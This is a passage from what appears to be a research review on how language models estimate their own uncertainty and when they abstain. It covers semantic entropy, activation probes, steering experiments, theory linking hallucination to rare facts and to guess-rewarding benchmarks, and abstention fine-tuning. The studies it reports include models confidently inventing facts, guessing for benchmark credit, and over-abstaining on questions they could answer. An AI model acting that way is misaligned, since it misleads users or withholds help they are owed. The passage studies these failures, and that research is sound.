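Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. If all five draws had named KRAS G12D, the entropy would have been 0 even though every answer was wrong. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method targets only what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They infer that confabulations made up much of the error in their tests, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle detect other mistakes too. That inference is weaker than it looks, because one of those methods was trained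 on only 400 questions per dataset.

Drawing ten answers and comparing them also takes a lot of compute. Oxford researchers later developed semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from the model's activations instead of from repeated answers. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes them as a follow-up that needs less compute.

### Signals inside the network

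A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to activations. Researchers often record the activations x, a list of thousands of numbers, at the end of a question, before the model has begun its answer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

w · x + b

tends to be positive for questions the model goes on to answer correctly and negative for the rest. An and colleagues treat the distance from the dividing line as the strength of the model's confidence. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead measure how much the parts of the network that store facts change the activations from layer to layer.

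Like P(IK), probes have trouble with new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues fitted probes that had an average AUROC of 0.69, and performance fell when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this weakness because it has no such training step.

A probe shows that activations contain information about correctness, but the model might not use it. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing what the model does. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each pattern of activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known entities, for which the model got at least two facts right, and unknown ones, for which it got every fact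 wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group. One became active for LeBron James, and another for the fictitious player Wilson Brown and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

The team then asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. When they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce that feature, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly fewer questions overall, but it also made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

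The researchers strengthened a feature by adding a vector about twice the size of the activations themselves, so this experiment is weak evidence of how much the feature matters in ordinary use. The removal experiment is better evidence. The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even when the name was familiar.

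These features came from the base model, yet they controlled abstention in the chat model. So post-training seems to have connected "I don't know" to a recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The connection was incomplete, since the chat model still leaned towards "yes" when asked directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, features for being unable to answer appear to be active by default. Features that mark the text as a chat with an assistant activate them directly, and names in general activate features for unfamiliar names. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses both, which allows the model to answer. Changing these features artificially can make the model act as if it knows something it doesn't, or doesn't know something it does. Recognising a name is only a rough guide to knowing a particular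 fact about the person, and the mechanism misfires when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and gave a false answer about a paper by that person, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the features for being unable to answer.

### Does confidence decide when a model abstains?

Kumaran's team at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. In the first phase, a model had to pick one of four options for each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers recorded its confidence. In the second phase, they gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Their prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

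GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers compared its first-phase confidence with other possible explanations for abstaining, including the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and how easily a search could find relevant text. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of abstaining fell by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The other three models in the analysis showed similar patterns. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

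In the third phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then used the difference between the two averages to push the activations towards high or low confidence on 500 other questions. Without any push, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

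The researchers estimated that 67% of the push's effect came from a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure needs caution because they defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and the abstention option. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so a push that widens this gap will reduce abstention almost by definition. The experiment shows that the direction controls abstention, but it can't fully separate the model's sense of which answer is right from a tendency to choose option five, the abstention option.

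The direction was also only weakly related to whether the model's answers were correct. As the push along it went from one extreme to the other, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Accuracy would have dropped much further if the extra questions had mostly been ones the model was likely to get wrong. A probe on the same activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.59.

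GPT-4o had a better signal but did not make full use of it. When it had to answer, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, so it avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers. Abstaining therefore raises its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. GPT-4o was right on 69% of the 434 questions it chose to answer. If its confidence ranked all 1,000 questions as well as it ranked the ones used for calibration, answering the 434 with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. A developer could hope to close that gap by training.

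The models' ratings of their own answers also influenced abstention. The researchers showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. These ratings were worse than the model's probabilities at picking out right answers, but they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. In a final phase, the prompt told the model how confident it had to be before answering, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions it declined.

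### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model could predict its own errors from features of the question that any reader could notice, such as an obscure name or a long calculation. To show self-knowledge, it would have to predict those errors better than another model could.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They first looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. In a second test, each model learned to predict both its own results and the other's. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85), but both predicted model A's results equally well. The predictions contained some information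 specific to each model, though most of what they captured was shared.

Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model's report about itself should count as introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of another model that has seen the same text. The paper applied this test to a model's temperature setting, which earlier work had found a model could infer from a sentence it had just written. But as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, models were judging by the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model that read the sentence guessed the temperature just as accurately.

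Training experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that models can be trained to report signals from their own activations, but leaves open whether they have privileged access without such training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks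 under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

These experiments mostly concern how a model behaves rather than whether its answers are correct. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied correctness directly in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one probe on a model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question, all to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. Gemma 2 was a partial exception, but its activations also best predicted the other models' errors, which suggests that it represents questions better in general.

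The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding the effect. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so an observer that could predict only its own errors would still predict most of the other model's. They repeated the comparison on the questions where the two models' results differed. On these, a model's own activations predicted its errors consistently better than the other model's activations did for factual questions, but not for maths. The advantage was small, at between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as an observer.

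Testing on questions where the two models disagree probably exaggerates even this small gain. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any signal of the observer's own success in its activations is misleading about the other model. That could happen only if the activations contained a signal specific to the observer, so the result still supports some self-knowledge about facts. The contrast with maths makes sense because recalling a fact depends on what a model happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a calculation depends largely on the problem itself, which any capable model can assess. The advantage on factual questions appeared only after the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which is consistent with it coming from the attempt to retrieve the fact.

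Probes of a model's activations may miss firmly held false beliefs, as semantic entropy does. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's activations look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves a right one. A probe would then detect whether the model has retrieved something, rather than whether the fact is right.

A filter that withholds doubtful answers can use a good estimate of difficulty from any source. Training examples, however, have to fit the model being trained, and labels based on another model's errors would be wrong for about 20% of factual questions.

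## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Models carry some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, yet they often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give two reasons. Pretraining produces models that invent facts, even when the training text contains no errors. Developers then have little incentive to train models to stop, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. A mathematical proof supports the first reason, and a survey of popular tests supports the second.

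### Generating valid text and recognising it

The proof links generating text to sorting finished texts into valid ones and errors, which Kalai's team call the Is-It-Valid problem. A language model gives every text a probability, so it can sort texts by labelling those above some cut-off valid and the rest errors. The theorem shows that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors, unless it is miscalibrated in a particular way.

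Take a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays. Some are valid (V) and the rest are errors (E), and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid texts. Half of the sorting test consists of texts drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for any model,

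err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts in the sorting test that the model puts in the wrong group.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the share of training text that they make up.

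The proof deals with the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it must generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to put valid texts below the cut-off. A calibrated model generates texts from below the cut-off as often as they occur in training. At most |V| valid texts lie below it, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so few of the texts generated from there can be valid and the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears again because valid texts make up only half of the sorting test.

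The theorem has to allow for models that never make errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks two such models. A model that always says "I don't know" misclassifies almost every other valid text, but its δ is close to 1 if that answer is rare in the training text, so the bound falls to zero. A model that matches the training distribution perfectly has a δ of zero, but it also classifies texts almost perfectly, so the bound is again close to zero.

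Real pretraining should lead to a small δ because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the training texts. Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 70% of the training text, but the model gives them a total probability of only 60%. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 100%, would reduce the loss. Kalai's team show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor equals δ in size. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish pretraining with δ near zero. A model needs little knowledge to achieve this. If it gave every plausible text the same probability, its δ would also be zero, but most of what it generated would be false.

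### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to recognise correct spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can recognise a correct birthday only if it has seen it. Kalai's team study an idealised version of such arbitrary facts, in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text contains N examples of questions with answers or abstentions. The singleton rate is the number of questions that it answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

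err ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of the 1,000 butterflies in a collection are each the only one of their species there, the next butterfly caught has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the collection. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further statements will give a birthday that the model has never seen.

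Training can't help with those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof that the missing dates could just as well be chosen after training, because they had no influence on the model. A guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, so guessing on 20% of questions gives an error rate of about 19.9%. The proof also describes a calibrated model with roughly this error rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest, saying "I don't know" only as often as the training text does.

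The result is approximate and needs a lot of data. At a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the formula guarantees a minimum error rate of just under 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with a hundred million. These rates assume that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. A user who asked mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers say it, but what those writers didn't know has no particular connection with what the model doesn't know.

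The training text mentions nearly all country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't require any errors. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. But a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Books and papers usually appear in many reference lists, yet models are known for inventing citations. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave a false title and the wrong year.

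Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control. The models predict each item from the one before and were trained on 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned T5-Small, an early Google language model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in training) of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model more miscalibrated and reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%, without reducing its accuracy when asked for particular facts. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%.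 Miscalibration therefore makes a lower error rate possible but does not ensure it.

The theory's assumptions are unrealistic in several ways. Real training text contains falsehoods, people can word a fact in many ways, and users' questions differ from the training text. Kalai's team expect each of these complications to increase errors. The theory also assumes that facts are random, which could make the bound too pessimistic for partly predictable facts, such as a person's nationality, which the name may suggest.

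### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove these errors without contradicting the proof. Suppose a model answers every birthday it has seen and says "I don't know" to the rest. In the example above, its δ would be about 20%, so the bound would fall to zero. This miscalibration is harmless to users, because the model is only saying "I don't know" more often than the training text does. Any confidence it states could still match its accuracy perfectly.

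Kalai's team argue that models keep guessing because of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. A search tool doesn't change this, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing.

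In June 2025, the team examined four leaderboards, which between them used ten benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

| How the benchmark grades a reply | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
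| Automatic check of the result | SWE-bench, IFEval | None |
| Rating by a language model out of 10 | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots, may favour guessing. It gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

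In the team's 2026 run of SimpleQA, o4-mini again beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
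| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score without the instruction came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

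Benchmark scores affect a model's ranking, and developers also use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. If a developer uses the same right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to guess.

### What later training does to confidence

Post-training can also distort the probabilities a developer might use to detect guesses. The 2025 preprint by Kalai's team reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning.

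Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute this overconfidence to what each training method optimises. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning teach a model to match how often each continuation occurs in the data. If 70% of the examples give one answer and 30% another, the model does best by assigning the first a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning instead favours whichever answer earns more reward, so even a slightly better answer gains probability with each update until the model is nearly certain of it. Preference optimisation has a similar effect because it widens the gap in probability between the preferred reply and the rejected one.

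To test this, Xie's team took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and increased its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The other two methods made its confidence less reliable. The comparison overstates how well supervised fine-tuning would work in general, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers.

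Moon tested successive versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions, and measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its share of right answers. Overconfidence rose in all four models between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But the models' scores under a stated penalty for wrong answers improved, so overconfident probabilities need not mean worse decisions about when to answer.

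A single correction removed most of the difference. The network first gives each option a score, and the option's probability is proportional to

exp(score / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of two options a probability of 70%, and further training doubles all its scores. The probability rises to 84%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. A probability of 90% would rise to 99%. Setting T to 2 halves the scores again and restores both original figures. Developers can find a suitable T by trying different values on questions with known answers.

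After Moon fitted a temperature for each version, calibration errors before and after preference optimisation differed by at most 0.015, and AUROCs by at most 0.016. This suggests that preference optimisation mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it, much as in the Anthropic model that Kadavath and colleagues tested.

The correction works well only if training has stretched the scores by a similar factor across questions. It also leaves the highest-scoring option unchanged, so a model that always picks that option will answer and abstain as it did before. A filter can use the corrected probabilities, but a user who sees only the reply does not benefit from them.

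The effect of training can also depend on when a developer measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and another from rewards for right answers (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's token probabilities (on-policy distillation). They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They used this measure first to predict which problems a model would solve, and then to choose which of its finished solutions to count in a vote on the answer.

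| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve. After it had finished, its confidence was the most useful of the four for picking good solutions. The measurement before reasoning uses only the probabilities for the first token, so it may reflect how the model tends to begin a solution more than how hard the problem is for it. The results also come from a single 7-billion-parameter model and one subject. But they do show that a confidence signal can be useful at one point in a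 reply and misleading at another.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's confidence a better guide to answer quality either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked how well confidence picked out good answers during ten passes through the training data. This measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, on a scale where random confidence scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

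Another common explanation for overconfidence is that human raters prefer confident answers. If they do, training on their ratings would make confident wording more likely, whether or not the answer was right. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) link overconfidence to models exploiting the reward in training on human feedback, but assert this without measuring what raters prefer.

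Moon's results don't settle whether raters prefer confident answers, because preference optimisation could sharpen a model's probabilities whatever the raters liked, and raters don't see the probabilities of multiple-choice options. A direct test would show raters the same answer worded with different degrees of confidence. Kalai's team cite evidence that training on human feedback also improves accuracy in some respects, by reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

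### How much the theory explains

The bound applies to pretrained models, but the public uses models that have also been post-trained. Kalai's team accept this limit on the bound. Their preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Presenting the work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

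Mohsin and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable for any model. In one proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the right answer to each question as something other than the answer the model at the same place in the list would give. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes.

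But the first proof counts every reply other than the right answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know", and the second does not allow the model to abstain. The proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but they don't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

Many errors have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, counts them correctly by spelling the word out. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike anything in it. Some problems, such as decrypting a message, may take too much computation to solve.

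The general theorem covers mistakes caused by weak models as well as by rare facts, since either can make a model bad at telling valid texts from errors. It does not show which cause produced a particular mistake, and the remedies differ. Better reasoning can fix a miscount but can't recover a birthday that was not in the training data.

The argument about incentives is less certain than the proof. The survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in finished models this causes. Developers do sometimes accept a lower score: OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though frequent abstention lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Scoring has also begun to change. In 2026, Anthropic reported a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

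Users could also reward guessing, for instance by abandoning a chatbot that often says "I don't know", and new benchmarks wouldn't change that. Kalai's team acknowledge that people rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so tests that state a penalty differ from ordinary use. In the team's experiment with four models, a filter that abstains raised scores when the scoring rule was stated and lowered them when it wasn't. That removes one reason for developers to reject such a filter, but the experiment did not test whether developers would adopt it or users would like the result.

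## Can a model learn from examples to admit ignorance?

The most direct way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is to fine-tune it on examples of when to say it. Because the examples must fit the particular model, developers first find out which questions it can answer. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, often several times each.
2. Grade its answers against an answer key.
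3. Label each question "known" or "unknown" according to the share of right answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the unknown ones.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly ten times out of ten, question B three times and question C never. Most versions of the recipe differ only in how they handle B. Zhang, Diao and colleagues published an early version, *R-Tuning*, in 2023. Yang, Chern and colleagues (*Alignment for Honesty*, 2023) and Cheng and colleagues followed with others. The table shows the reply each version would train the model to give.

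| Labelling rule | A (10 of 10 right) | B (3 of 10) | C (0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng: all ten right | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Yang: at least one right | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |
| Yang: one example per sample | Ten answers | Three answers, seven "I don't know" | Ten "I don't know" |
| R-Tuning: one attempt only | Answer, "I am sure" | Answer, usually with "I am unsure" | Answer, "I am unsure" |

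The cut-off sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it. Yang's 10% cut-off suits someone who would deduct only 0.11 points for a wrong answer if a right one earned one point, while Cheng's rule suits someone who tolerates almost no errors. If each sampled answer becomes a separate training example, the model learns to decline questions like B about 70% of the time. Greedy decoding then picks the more probable reply, so the effective cut-off is roughly 50%. Training builds the developer's chosen rule into the model's weights.

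### What the early versions gained and lost

R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds a statement of certainty. A model trained this way therefore still gives an answer when it is unsure, and the system must withhold that answer for the response to count as an abstention. Zhang's team measured average precision, which rises when a model answers more questions correctly and when it ranks right answers above wrong ones. On factual questions from subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1. R-Tuning also led the larger model to decline 96% of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

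A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions gives little evidence of whether a model also abstains on questions it could answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measured this over-abstention in Llama 3.2 3B trained with R-Tuning, using a special token in place of "I am unsure". It compared R-Tuning with a method that samples five answers to each question and weights the training example by (number right + 1)/6. That method assigns the special token only to questions where all five answers are wrong. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and precision figures.

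| Test questions | Method | Right answers marked as doubtful | Wrong answers marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| | Weighted training | 11% | 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| | Weighted training | 22% | 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| | Weighted training | 4% | 22% |

On medical questions, R-Tuning marked most answers as doubtful, whether they were right or wrong, and weighted training better separated right answers from wrong ones. On science questions, weighted training mainly marked fewer answers as doubtful, and it left 78% of the errors unmarked.

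Cheng's team also found a serious drawback to fine-tuning. They measured how often Llama-2-7b-chat either answered correctly or declined a question it did not know. This share was 67% with a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and 75% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model also declined 43% of the questions it knew by the ten-out-of-ten rule, and its correct answers fell from 37% to 29% of all questions.

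Yang's team trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 trivia questions. With the 10% cut-off, it declined to answer 48% of the questions that neither the original nor the trained model answered correctly, and 10% of those the original had got right. Training on one example per sample raised these figures to 68% and 16%. A version that stated its confidence in words before each answer declined 59% and 11%, and its accuracy was almost the same as before training. Ratings of its help with other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing, hardly changed.

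### Preference pairs and rejection tokens

Preference pairs, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also show a model which replies to avoid. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of their data, then sampled its replies to the other half. For an unknown question, they marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer. For a known question, they marked the right answer as better than "I don't know", which discourages the model from abstaining too often.

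Training on preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning brought right answers back up to 39% of all trivia questions. Justified abstentions fell from 46% to 39%, but the combined share of right answers and justified abstentions rose to 78%. On real Google queries, the combined share was 67%, below the 70% from supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference pairs had made the model answer more often, which helped less on these queries because it knew fewer of the answers.

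Another approach adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target gives the correct next token a probability of 100%. SEAL, a method from 2025, changes the target when the model's most probable token is wrong. For instance, if the model favours "Belmopan" where the text has "Punta Gorda", the new target might give 70% to "Punta" and 30% to the rejection token. Cohen and colleagues (*I Don't Know*, 2024) trained models with such a token and reported that the models expressed uncertainty where they had previously made mistakes, with only a small loss of knowledge.

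*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that SEAL was less accurate than weighted training, by up to 4 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets. However, the comparison counted right answers marked as doubtful for weighted training but not for SEAL. If only unmarked right answers count, SEAL scores higher on all five datasets.

Weighted training worked better with the token after the answer than before it. A token at the start commits the model to abstaining before it has produced an answer to assess.

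### Removing doubtful labels

Questions like B cause trouble for any rule that sorts them into known and unknown. If a model is right half the time, a label based on one attempt is a coin toss. Two similar questions can then get opposite labels, and training on both pulls the weights in contradictory directions. GeoDe, which An and colleagues released in April 2026, leaves such questions out:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers fit a linear probe to its activations at the end of each question, to separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
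2. The probe's dividing surface is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each of the roughly 77,000 remaining questions, the researchers calculate the signed distance d = (w · x + b)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.
3. They keep the quarter of the questions farthest from the hyperplane on either side.
4. They fine-tune the model to give the correct answer where d is positive and to say "I don't know" where it is negative.

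A second version reads the activations after the model has answered. The team's reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F-scores, one for answering known questions and one for declining unknown ones. The table gives this score for the version that reads the question. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the other three columns test transfer.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (NQ) | SciQ | SimpleQA |
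|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| | GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| | GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe scored higher than R-Tuning throughout, but for Qwen3 the gains on SciQ and SimpleQA were less than one point. With Qwen3 on TriviaQA, scores rose with the training examples' distance from the hyperplane, from 73.2 for the nearest quarter to 74.6 for a middle quarter and 77.6 for the farthest quarter. Keeping only the farthest 6% left too little data, and the score fell to 68.1.

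A simpler filter gets nearly half of GeoDe's gain for Qwen3 on TriviaQA and NQ. It samples ten answers to each question and drops the question if some are right and others wrong, which would remove B. R-Tuning with this filter scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ.

The reliability score also reflects a choice about how heavily to penalise wrong answers, which it doesn't make explicit. The team tested models on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Without abstention training, the model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. GeoDe's answer-reading version had the best reliability score, with 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. Training on the probe's labels without removing doubtful questions gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, this unfiltered version scores higher than GeoDe. The two are about equal if a wrong answer loses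 three points, and GeoDe is clearly better if it loses nine.

An's team also varied the share of known questions in a training set of fixed size. A larger share produced more right answers and more wrong ones. They concluded that this kind of training can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time. Their tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly short answers.

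### Teaching a model to grade itself

A model can learn to estimate the probability that its answer is right, instead of learning when to decline. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) graded answers from six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and used the grades as training data. They compared a probe on the unchanged model with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. The best version combined LoRA with a prompt asking whether the proposed answer was correct.

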